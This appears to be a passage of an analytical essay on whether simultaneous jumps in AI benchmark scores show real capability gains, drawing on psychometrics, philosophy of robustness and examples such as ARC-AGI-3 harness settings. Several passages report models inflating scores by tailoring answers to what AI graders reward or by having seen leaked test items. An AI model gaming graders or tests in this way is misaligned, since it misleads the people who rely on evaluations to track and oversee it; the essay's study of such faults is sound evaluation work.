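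Researchers often look for such patterns with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few hidden quantities called factors. Kearns applied it to 4,395 open-weight models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and it rose with the number of parameters. Kearns thinks this factor mostly reflects model size and is not a capability. He therefore proposes a version that includes model size and assumes S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third on multi-step tasks.

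The general factor seems to have broken up mostly because of the change of scale, and including model size may not have been the cause. Kearns also fitted a version with S-shaped curves but no model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. Removing the effect of size directly from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The three factors also start to rise at successively larger model sizes, so they may reflect levels of difficulty more than kinds of ability.

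Philosophers of science would say that correlations can't show whether two benchmarks measure the same capability until someone has specified which correlations to expect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations between that ability, other abilities and concrete tasks. He argues that researchers should set out this network first and then build benchmarks for the tasks in it. He suggests starting with a leading theory of human intelligence, in which narrow tasks make up broad abilities and a general factor links the broad abilities to one another. Under that theory, benchmark scores for reasoning should rise with scores for working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and be unrelated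 to scores for emotional intelligence.

A network of this kind allows for a general factor, so strong correlations among capabilities don't by themselves rule out a separate capability for reasoning. But a network for humans may not fit AI models. Freiesleben notes that some studies find language models with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores. Either the benchmarks or the theory could be at fault, and he would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because the field has only recently begun to validate them.

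### When several reasoning tests jump together

If one general factor dominates, a break on several reasoning tests may not show that reasoning in particular has changed. Suppose that scores on a reasoning test rise by 0.8 points for each unit of general ability and by 0.3 for each unit of a separate reasoning ability. A gain of three units in general ability raises the score by 2.4 points, and so does a gain of eight units in reasoning ability alone. Adding ten more reasoning tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because either gain would raise all the scores by the same amount. A medical knowledge test that depends only on general ability, also at 0.8 points per unit, would distinguish them, since its score should rise by 2.4 points in the first case and stay the same in the second.

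Both explanations involve better models, so the distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the models have improved. It matters much more to someone who attributes the break to a particular cause, such as a training method aimed at reasoning, or who expects the gains to stay within mathematics and coding. Analysts who claim that reasoning has accelerated need evidence from tests of other capabilities.

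### Agreement at one time and agreement in change

The correlations so far show whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. Two tests can be correlated in this way and still show different changes over time, which matters when judging a trend break. Human IQ scores are the best-studied example. Average scores in richer countries rose substantially over the twentieth century, which is known as the Flynn effect. People who do well on one part of an IQ test also tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. If *g* had risen, the parts that depend on it most should have gained most.

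*To g or Not to g?* tested this with scores from 1,187 American children aged 7 to 15, who took three versions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999. The gains did not match how much each subtest depended on *g*. Scores on performance subtests rose more than the theory predicted, and scores on verbal subtests rose less. In Austria, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among abilities weakened, which the researchers attributed to people becoming more specialized.

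To decide whether such gains are gains in ability, psychologists use a test of measurement invariance. Their model of a subtest score is:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how much the score rises for each unit of ability, and the intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero. A test is invariant over time if both stay the same from one generation to the next, so that two people of equal ability can expect equal scores whenever they were born. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, showed that the loadings and intercepts both have to be equal, though many researchers believed that equal loadings were enough. For example, if one subtest in a mathematics battery relied heavily on language, pupils who knew the language less well would score lower on it than others with the same mathematical ability.

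Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied the method to five intelligence tests. They had new data on three Dutch tests, including adult scores from 1967 to 1999, and reanalysed two published data sets. They found that the tests were not invariant across generations, because on some subtests the later generation scored differently from what its estimated abilities implied. The raw gains therefore couldn't be taken as gains in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

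Some changes in scores pass this check. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that scores on a reasoning test with figures fell by about five IQ points per decade. The test passed a strict invariance check, so the researchers concluded that the ability itself had declined.

Correlations between tests can't replace this check. If everyone in the later generation gains ten points on one subtest, the order of the test-takers stays the same, and so does every correlation within that generation. The same would be true if a change in training raised every new AI model's score on one benchmark by ten points. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns of correlation in older and newer models, but this doesn't show that a given score means the same thing in both groups.

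Epoch AI's index assumes invariance, because it fits one difficulty and one discrimination for each benchmark across models of all ages. Analysts could test this assumption by matching old and new models that do equally well on most benchmarks, then comparing them on the one that no longer agrees with the rest. If the old models score 50% on a contest test and the matched new ones score 65%, something other than the common ability has raised the score, perhaps leaked problems or a real gain specific to contests. The comparison needs new models weak enough to match old ones, and small recent models may be.

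The same comparison is possible within a single benchmark. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* concludes that researchers can now predict which items within a fairly uniform intelligence test will show the largest gains over generations. If a jump in an AI benchmark score came mostly from one type of question, that would narrow down the cause.

### Control measures

A control measure is a test on which a proposed explanation implies no break. Campbell and Fiske used tests that share neither trait nor method as controls, and called their correlations control values. Desai and colleagues checked their BBQ result against a benchmark for over-refusal. Their procedure had linked BBQ to reasoning, but it did not link the over-refusal benchmark to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, which suggests that the procedure doesn't link tests to reasoning indiscriminately.

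For trend breaks, different explanations predict different patterns across the invented tests. Suppose that the multiple-choice mathematics test has just jumped.

| Explanation | Written maths test | Multiple-choice medicine test | Old models, retested on multiple-choice maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are better at maths only | Break | No break | Same scores |
| Models are better at everything | Break | Break | Same scores |
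| Models are better at multiple choice | No break | Break | Same scores |
| Testing conditions are more generous | Break | Break | Higher scores |

A control test is informative only if its score could have changed. Scores stay flat on a saturated test whatever happens to capability, and also on a test that is far too hard, as FrontierMath was for OpenAI's o1-mini. A test with low discrimination can also fail to show a real change.

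Knowledge tests can serve as controls for a claim about a trend break in reasoning, even though the two kinds of test rank models very similarly. A control only has to be able to change at a different rate from the reasoning tests, as the parts of the IQ tests did. Tests that rank models differently seem scarce. In Desai and colleagues' data, the only capability tests that did so were for summarization, and the reason may be their scoring, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text.

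Often the control will move a little. Suppose reasoning tests rise 20 points above trend and knowledge tests in the same format rise 8. Attributing the 12-point difference to reasoning is valid only if a point means the same on both tests, which raw scores don't guarantee. Analysts should also name their controls before they see the new scores, because with dozens of benchmarks available, someone can nearly always find one that stayed flat.

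## Why agreement between measures would point to the models

If several tests do measure the same ability and show the same break, the agreement claim attributes the break to a change in the models. Written out in full, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Several measures of one ability show a break in the same direction, starting with the same models.
2. If the models' ability had changed, breaks on all of these measures would be fairly likely.
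3. If it had not changed, each break would need some other cause, such as a flaw in one benchmark, different testing conditions or chance.
4. No such cause is likely to move all the measures at once.
5. Without a change in the models, the agreement would therefore be an unlikely coincidence.
6. A change in the models was not very unlikely to begin with.
7. So a change in the models is the best explanation.

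This kind of argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, because unlikely coincidences do happen. Its most doubtful premise, and the one that most of the philosophical literature on the subject is about, is that no other cause is likely to move all the measures at once.

Inferring a real change in capability from agreement between measures requires that such a change was plausible beforehand, a premise people tend to leave out. Suppose a company releases an old model under a new name, with its parameters unchanged, and its scores on five benchmarks jump. The model can't have improved, since it is the same model, so something about the testing must have raised all five scores.

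### The argument from coincidence

The standard scientific example of this reasoning is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist. Perrin compared thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount (one mole) of any substance, which is about 6 × 10²³. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the jostling of tiny grains in water and radioactive decay, yet their results roughly agreed. If molecules didn't exist, there would be no such number to find, and no reason for thirteen unrelated methods to give similar values.

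*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes two philosophers who turned this kind of case into a general argument in the 1980s. In 1984 Wesley Salmon stressed how varied Perrin's substances and phenomena were, and he later wrote that the agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms. In 1983 Ian Hacking argued that people should trust what they see through a microscope because different kinds of microscope show the same features, although they rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". A flaw in one kind would be unlikely to produce the same false image in another.

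The philosopher William Wimsatt had already described the general method in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. He recommended looking for such results, finding the conditions under which they hold, and explaining the cases where they don't. He counted Campbell and Fiske's grid of traits and methods as an example.

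Wimsatt argues for robustness with a calculation. If each of m independent methods is wrong with probability p, all of them are wrong together with probability pᵐ. With three methods and p = 0.1, that is one in a thousand. By contrast, an argument that needs every step to be right gets weaker with each added step. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of error, the whole argument succeeds only 35% of the time.

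The calculation is valid only if the methods fail independently, and Wimsatt gave an example where they didn't. Group selection is natural selection that acts on whole groups of animals instead of on individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, nearly all of which implied that it would rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found it strong enough to overwhelm selection on individuals in the opposite direction. When he reexamined the twelve models, he found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which independently made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of these assumptions, and five used all of them. The modelers included both supporters and skeptics of group selection, so bias toward one side can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed a habit of simplification that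 both sides shared.

Microscopes have produced a false agreement too. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. One of them, Fitz-James, saw it with both light and electron microscopes, in cells preserved in several different ways, and even in living bacteria, using a special stain. Most scientists now think mesosomes are an artifact. Stegenga and Menon trace the agreement to a sample-preparation technique that all of Fitz-James's observations shared. The error arose before the cells reached the microscope, so using microscopes that rely on what Hacking calls "unrelated chunks of physics" did not prevent it.

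### Three agreeing measures in numbers

Wimsatt's formula gives the chance that all the methods mislead people together. To find out how strongly agreement favors a real change, one also needs the chance of agreement when the change is real, since imperfect measures can miss it. The usual way of comparing the two is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = chance that all measures break if ability changed ÷ chance that all measures break if it did not

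Suppose that each measure shows a real change with a chance of 0.8 and breaks falsely with a chance of 0.1, and that there are three of them. If the measures err independently, the chances multiply:

ratio = 0.8³ ÷ 0.1³ = 0.512 ÷ 0.001 = 512

Each measure that shows a break multiplies the odds of a real change by 8. Someone who thought a real change had a 10% chance starts at odds of 1 to 9. A break on one measure brings the odds to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance, and breaks on all three bring them to 512 to 9, or 98%.

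The inputs are only illustrative, and a false-break chance of 0.1 may be too low. Replacing it with the 38% false-alarm rate from Ho and colleagues' simulations lowers the ratio for three measures from 512 to about 9. The 38% rate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts false breaks at any date, whereas measures agree only if their breaks start with the same models. Even so, the ratio depends heavily on the quality of each measure.

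### The ceiling that a shared fault sets

So far, a false break on one measure has told us nothing about the others. Now add a 5% chance of a shared fault that moves all three measures, whether or not the models' ability has changed. In AI testing it might be a more generous allowance of computation on every benchmark. In the other 95% of cases, the measures err independently as before. The chance that all three break is then:

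- without a real change: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.05095
- with a real change: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8³ = 0.5364

The ratio is 0.5364 ÷ 0.05095, or about 10.5. Someone who started at 10% now ends up at 54% instead of 98%. Nearly all that drop comes from the 0.05 in the first line, because the chance of three separate accidents coinciding was tiny.

The ratio can't exceed 20, however many measures agree. Adding measures shrinks the chance of separate accidents towards zero, but the 5% remains, so the bottom of the ratio never falls below 0.05. The top is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The table gives the ratio when every measure shows the break.

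| Number of measures | No shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault, and a real change always shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 64 | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 512 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 7.2 | just under 20 |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 3.0 | just under 20 |

In the third column, the ratio peaks at two measures and then falls. If a real change has only a 0.8 chance of moving each measure, it will move all ten just 11% of the time, whereas the shared fault moves all ten whenever it occurs. Perfect agreement among many imperfect measures is therefore a little suspicious.

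In this model, eight breaks out of ten would be much better evidence than ten out of ten. The ratio would be over 800,000, because the shared fault always moves every measure and so could not have left two flat. Real faults are rarely so uniform. If the fault moved each measure with probability 0.8, as a real change does, the ratio for eight out of ten would drop back below 20.

The 5% is a guess, because nobody knows the chance of a shared fault, but the ceiling can be worked out for any guess as 1 divided by that chance. Going from 10% to 95% confidence in a real change takes a ratio of 171, which no amount of agreement can provide unless the chance of a shared fault is below about 0.6%. An analyst who can't defend a figure that low shouldn't claim 95% confidence from agreement alone.

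Effort is best spent on making a shared fault less likely. Cutting the chance of one from 5% to 1% raises the ratio for three measures from 10.5 to 47, a larger gain than any number of extra measures with the same fault could give.

### When varied evidence confirms less than repeated evidence

The premises above depend on the idea that agreement between different measures is stronger evidence than the same result repeated on one measure. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Landes (2021) lists classical treatments going back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Since the early 2000s, several philosophers have shown that the thesis can fail.

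The first counterexamples came from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either reliable, in which case its reports are always right, or unreliable, in which case it gives a positive report with some fixed chance whatever the truth is. Suppose that an instrument has a 30% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives positive reports 20% of the time. In the simplest case, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, the ratios are:

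- two positive reports from one instrument: (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2²) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.328 ÷ 0.028 = 11.7
- one positive report from each of two independent instruments: (0.44 ÷ 0.14)² = 9.9

The repeated evidence is stronger because it also suggests that the instrument works. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time.

This result assumes that an unreliable instrument produces each report at random, like a new coin toss. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often persistently biased in one direction. With the same numbers, a second report from one biased instrument adds nothing, because it was bound to repeat the first. The ratio is 3.1 for two reports from that instrument and still 9.9 for two independent instruments, so varied evidence is again stronger.

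Claveau's picture fits AI benchmarks better. If a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, running the benchmark again will produce the same inflated score, so repetition can't show whether the score is sound. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* makes a related criticism of Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which even a very long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. Its own model gives reliable instruments some random error and makes biased ones less than perfectly consistent. The thesis still fails in this model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

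When Claveau modelled sources as partly independent, sharing some of their reasons for error, he found cases where a little more independence lowered the support for the hypothesis. This happened only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and he suggested that the thesis might assume that sources are reasonably trustworthy.

Claveau and Grenier (2019) showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this defense doesn't work. They distinguished two ways evidence can vary. Two reports may come from sources that go wrong for different reasons, or they may concern different consequences of the hypothesis. Evidence can have either kind of variety without the other.

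In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a 50% probability. One source, which is 75% likely to be reliable, reports on its consequences. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. A second positive report on the same consequence leaves it at 79%, since the source was bound to repeat itself. But if the second positive report is instead about a different consequence, the probability falls to 67%.

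This counterintuitive drop occurs because the second success was so unlikely. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences hold only about 11% of the time, whereas a source biased towards positive reports would report both every time. The two reports therefore raise the chance of such a bias from 8% to 67%. The third column of the table above falls for the same reason.

In benchmarking, the example corresponds to tests whose scores seldom move when capability really changes, such as tests that are nearly saturated or far too hard for current models. If several of these scores jump together, and one laboratory ran all the tests with the same software, there is good reason to suspect the software. Insensitive tests can still be useful, since the two reports in the example together left the hypothesis more likely than it was at the start.

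Claveau and Grenier also found that even when sources err independently, testing a second consequence can support the hypothesis less than testing the same one again (79% against 85% in the case they work through). Comparing one consequence with two, they found such reversals in 28% of their parameter combinations when the sources share their reliability and in 18% when they don't. These percentages are not the chance of meeting a reversal in practice, because the combinations are not equally likely. A reversal can happen only if the consequences are more reliably absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true.

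One form of the thesis held in Claveau and Grenier's model, where replacing sources that share all their reasons for error with sources that share none always strengthened the support for the hypothesis. They conclude that the thesis as a whole is a rule of thumb with many exceptions. Someone choosing benchmarks can therefore rely more safely on separate sources of error than on varied content.

### The independence that the argument needs

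Discussions of agreement between measures often treat measures as independent if they are made differently, with different builders, questions and software. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and contrast it with conditional probabilistic independence. Two pieces of evidence have the second kind if each supports the hypothesis and, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning about one doesn't change the chance of the other.

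The second kind allows the multiplication 8 × 8 × 8. Stegenga and Menon prove that two pieces of evidence that meet this condition always support a hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. Ontic independence doesn't guarantee this, as they show with an invented murder case.

Half of the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla, a part of San Diego. A detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood that must both be the murderer's. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the other suspects. Each clue alone raises the chance that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%. The tests for hair and blood have nothing in common, and both results are correct.

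Something similar could happen with benchmarks. Suppose that developers usually improve models at either mathematics or computer security in each release, but not both, and that leaked questions usually inflate scores on both. A jump in either score could then be evidence of real improvement, but a jump in both would suggest a leak.

Stegenga and Menon admit that their cases are contrived and don't claim that such cases are common. Someone might object that the clues were never independent, because hair color and blood type are correlated differently in the two groups. They answer that this objection concedes their point, because it makes independence depend on the hypothesis. We can't tell whether two measures are independent enough by looking at the measures alone.

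Two measures can also share a great deal without harm. Stegenga and Menon note that every pair of scientific methods has some theory in common, and that this matters only if the theory has a real chance of being wrong. All AI benchmarks, for example, assume that computers add up scores correctly, which is a safe assumption. A shared feature weakens the evidence from agreement only to the extent that it might have produced the break by itself.

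A shared weakness also doesn't make the conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued that genes consist of DNA, after finding that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another. They had six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics answered that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% undetected protein, and that this protein could have been the real cause. Avery's conclusion was correct, but the criticism was fair, because the six results gave much less support than six independent ones would have.

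The most serious limitation Stegenga and Menon identify is that investigators can seldom know that conditional independence holds, because they would need to know how every measure behaves both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Stegenga and Menon also stress that the guarantee is modest, since it covers only some extra support from a second piece of evidence, and many users of the coincidence argument want much more.

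### Ruling out rival explanations

If independence is so hard to establish, analysts might do better to ask what each new measure rules out. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) bases its account of agreement on this idea. Its main example is the motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in water in 1827. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to the plant he was studying, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then considered a vital force in living matter, but found the same motion in powdered minerals. By the early twentieth century, Einstein and Perrin could explain the motion by moving molecules in the liquid, with few rival explanations left.

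Brown's experiments were far from independent. They used similar liquids, containers and lighting, so an error in one would have made an error in the next more likely. Schupbach argues that they were still exactly as diverse as they needed to be. On his account, a new measure is valuable if we would expect it to agree with the earlier ones under the favored hypothesis but to disagree under a particular rival. If it agrees, that rules out the rival.

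How much this helps depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose that scores on a mathematics benchmark have jumped, and an analyst gives these probabilities to the possible causes:

| Explanation | Before | After a jump on newly written questions | After a jump with a corrected answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 30% | 60% | 32% |
| Leaked questions | 50% | 0% | 53% |
| Wrong answer key | 5% | 10% | 0% |
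| Anything else | 15% | 30% | 16% |

Newly written questions can't have leaked, so a jump in scores on them rules out leakage, the leading alternative explanation, and doubles the probability of a real improvement. Correcting the answer key barely changes that probability, because it rules out an explanation that was already considered unlikely. The table assumes that each new result was equally likely under all the remaining explanations.

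Schupbach's account also shows how to get past the limit that a shared fault puts on the ratio. Suppose three measures agree and there is a 5% chance that they share a fault, which gives a ratio of 10.5. If a fourth measure is open to the same fault and also agrees, the ratio falls to 8.8. If the fault can't affect the fourth measure, its agreement multiplies the ratio by 8, to 84. One test that the suspected fault can't affect therefore adds more evidence than any number of tests that might share it.

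Stegenga and Menon accept Schupbach's criticism that probabilistic independence falls well short of explaining all the force people attribute to agreement between methods. But they defend conditional independence as a good account of one kind of independent evidence, since conditionally independent evidence always adds support. The two views are compatible in practice. An analyst can use conditional independence to calculate how much support several measures add, and Schupbach's approach to decide which measure to add next.

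Schupbach's calculation assumes that agreement is almost impossible under the rival hypothesis and almost certain under the favored one, but real benchmarks seldom meet these conditions. If the newly written questions had a 0.1 chance of showing a jump under a leak and a 0.8 chance under every other explanation, then after a jump a leak would still have an 11% probability, and a real improvement would reach 53% instead of 60%. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) questions how far Schupbach's account applies when the things that agree are theoretical models.

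Researchers can't deliberately rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. In the table, ruling out the leak doubles the probability of "anything else" from 15% to 30%, because it raises the probability of unnamed causes by the same factor as that of a real improvement. Calling a change in the AI models the best explanation therefore means only that it is better than the others on the list. Wade's beetle experiments exposed a fault that nobody had suspected, and he found it only because he had a result that disagreed with the theoretical models.

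Finally, a rival explanation and the favored hypothesis can both be true. A new model may be better at mathematics and may also have seen some of the questions. Schupbach still treats such explanations as competitors, because once a leak fully accounts for a jump in scores, the jump gives no further reason to believe the model improved. Ruling out the leak typically makes the jump evidence of improvement again. If the leak is real, the model may still have improved, but analysts would need a measure the leak can't have affected to find out by how much.

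## What the measures must not share

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its news was true. Their agreement is worthless as a check, because any mistake in one copy is in all of them. A second newspaper would be a better check, unless both papers had printed the same agency report. AI benchmarks often have the same problem. They have different names, builders and questions, but part of what goes into their scores comes from the same source. If that shared part could raise scores by itself, it limits what the benchmarks' agreement can show, however many of them there are.

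### Leaked questions and similar training

Suppose a company trains its new model on web pages collected after three mathematics benchmarks appeared online. Scores on all three will jump at once. A single leak can also affect several tests because benchmark builders borrow from one another. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. For 7.7%, another benchmark was the only source of tasks.

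The usual sign of a leak is a gap between a model's scores on items it could have seen and items it couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security benchmark, but 39% on a rebuilt version without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have read public write-ups of the old vulnerabilities during training, but the newer ones may also be harder. Separating these explanations would take results on both versions from a model or people that couldn't have read the write-ups.

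Some benchmark builders keep their items unpublished. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports the best scores only on unpublished or partly private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Even these items usually reach a company's servers when an outside group tests the company's model. Secrecy also doesn't keep models from training on similar puzzles. In 2025 some models used ARC's color code correctly although the prompt hadn't explained it, which suggests they had trained this way.

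Training on similar tasks is harder to classify than a leak, because it can teach a real skill. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program rewards the successful attempts. This works best on tasks a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Benchmark builders prefer such tasks for the same reason. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. In many workplaces, by contrast, the goal changes partway through a task, and people disagree about whether the result is good. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

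If several laboratories expand this kind of training in the same year, scores on mathematics, coding and puzzle benchmarks will all rise faster. An analyst would then be right to report that models have become much better at checkable tasks, but may be wrong to report that they have become much better at programming or research. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspects that this model, like other recent ones, does best where answers are verifiable. Benchmark builders may make the problem worse if they write tests of whatever the models have just learned to do.

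To find a fault that automatically checked benchmarks share, analysts need results that no program can score, such as expert reviews of finished work or records of how often a company uses what the model produces. These results come slowly and are noisy, and experts disagree, so a real change in capability could take a year or more to show up in them.

### Graders

A benchmark's grader may be a human, another AI model, or a program that compares the answer with a key. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some answers and 17.1% used an AI judge. Each method can produce a common break in a different way.

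The risk with an AI judge is that models learn what such judges reward. If developers train against AI judges that favor long, confident answers, new models will write such answers and gain on every benchmark with a similar judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports a heavy user's impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". Desai and colleagues found that tests with an AI judge tended to agree with one another, so the risk is not only theoretical.

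Exact matching also rewards models for following the answer format, as it did on four of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues excluded. If a new generation of models follows formatting instructions better, scores rise on every exact-match test, and the gain can look like better knowledge or reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and letting models retry, so that formatting mistakes don't count as a lack of ability.

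Analysts can check graders easily if they have saved the models' answers. If the company behind an AI judge replaces it with a more lenient version in the month of the break, regrading the old models' saved answers with the new judge will raise their scores too, and that rise is the judge's contribution. A judge that favors the new models' style is harder to catch this way because the old answers' scores don't change, so people have to grade a sample of old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

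### Tools, prompts and token budgets

The conditions of a test can affect a score as much as the questions do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that people can solve every game and that the best models at the time scored below 1%. Mowshowitz quotes two scores that GPT-6.2 Astra got in November 2026, 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

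The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI investigated this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and published the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some short notes, so the model had to make sense of the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and condensed long records. In its own tests, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

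ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model on both setups. The table lists them beside the July scores and includes the earlier GPT-5.5 score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning and condenses records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
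| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Both columns show a large jump at GPT-6 Astra, of 55 points in one and about 62 in the other, so the setup can't explain the whole jump. The comparison that spread in the press, from 7.8% to 99.9%, changed both the model and the setup. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. ARC Prize's *Results* still mixes the two setups, listing GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column. A plot of that column would show a jump of 92 points in eight weeks.

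ARC-AGI-3 is only one benchmark, but the same change could raise scores on many. Keeping a model's reasoning between steps should help on most long tasks that involve tools. If the builders of five such benchmarks adopted it in the month of a big release, scores on all five would jump even though the questions were the same.

The remedy is to test both an old and a new model under both old and new conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the standard setup in July. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, reported that the same model scored 99.95% with Strands's tools, and TNW reports that the model also completed every level with Nvidia's software. Both companies were showing what their software could do, so these results are less reliable than ARC Prize's tests. If they are accurate, a model from July, given the right tools, could already do nearly everything credited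 to GPT-6 Astra in the September headline.

ARC Prize originally kept custom tools off its official leaderboard because, The Decoder reported, the benchmark was supposed to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the human intelligence put into a system built for one task. The foundation had some evidence for this policy from tests with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-crafted software scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's adapted setup differs from that software because any developer can use its two settings, and neither contains anything about the games. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

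Holding the conditions fixed solves only part of the problem. The old software put models that rely on their private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than models without any. When a new generation depends on a feature that the fixed setup lacks, its scores will fall below what it can do, and a real break will look smaller than it is. To track a trend, analysts can report one series with fixed conditions and another with each model's best general-purpose conditions. A break that appears in both is much harder to attribute to the setup.

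### Human baselines

Some measures express a model's performance relative to people. METR's time horizon depends on how long skilled people take to complete each task. ARC Prize sets the difficulty of its games by testing people, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. An error in the human baseline can bend the trend line if it is larger for some tasks than for others, whereas an error by the same factor on every task only shifts the line up or down.

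Suppose that five successive models can really manage tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The contractors who did the tasks to set their lengths didn't know the software, which barely slowed them on short tasks but doubled their times on everything over three hours. The measured horizons are then 1, 2, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the horizon seems to quadruple between the second and third models. If another group builds its own tasks but hires similar contractors, its measure will jump at the same model.

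Good baselines for long tasks are hard to get. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept weeks of such work. Two groups may therefore both use expert estimates instead, and the experts may misjudge long tasks in the same direction.

The clearest sign of a bad baseline is that the break follows the length of the task, not the date. If models from a company that is a year behind show the same break a year later, when they reach the same three-hour tasks, the baseline is probably wrong. Analysts can also check the baseline by having different people time a sample of the long tasks again.

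### Overlapping indices and chosen scores

Agreement between two indices means little if they contain the same benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but all of their benchmarks are also in the main ECI, so a break in both the mathematics index and the ECI is partly the same break counted twice. The cyber index is a better check because it includes many security benchmarks that are not in the main ECI.

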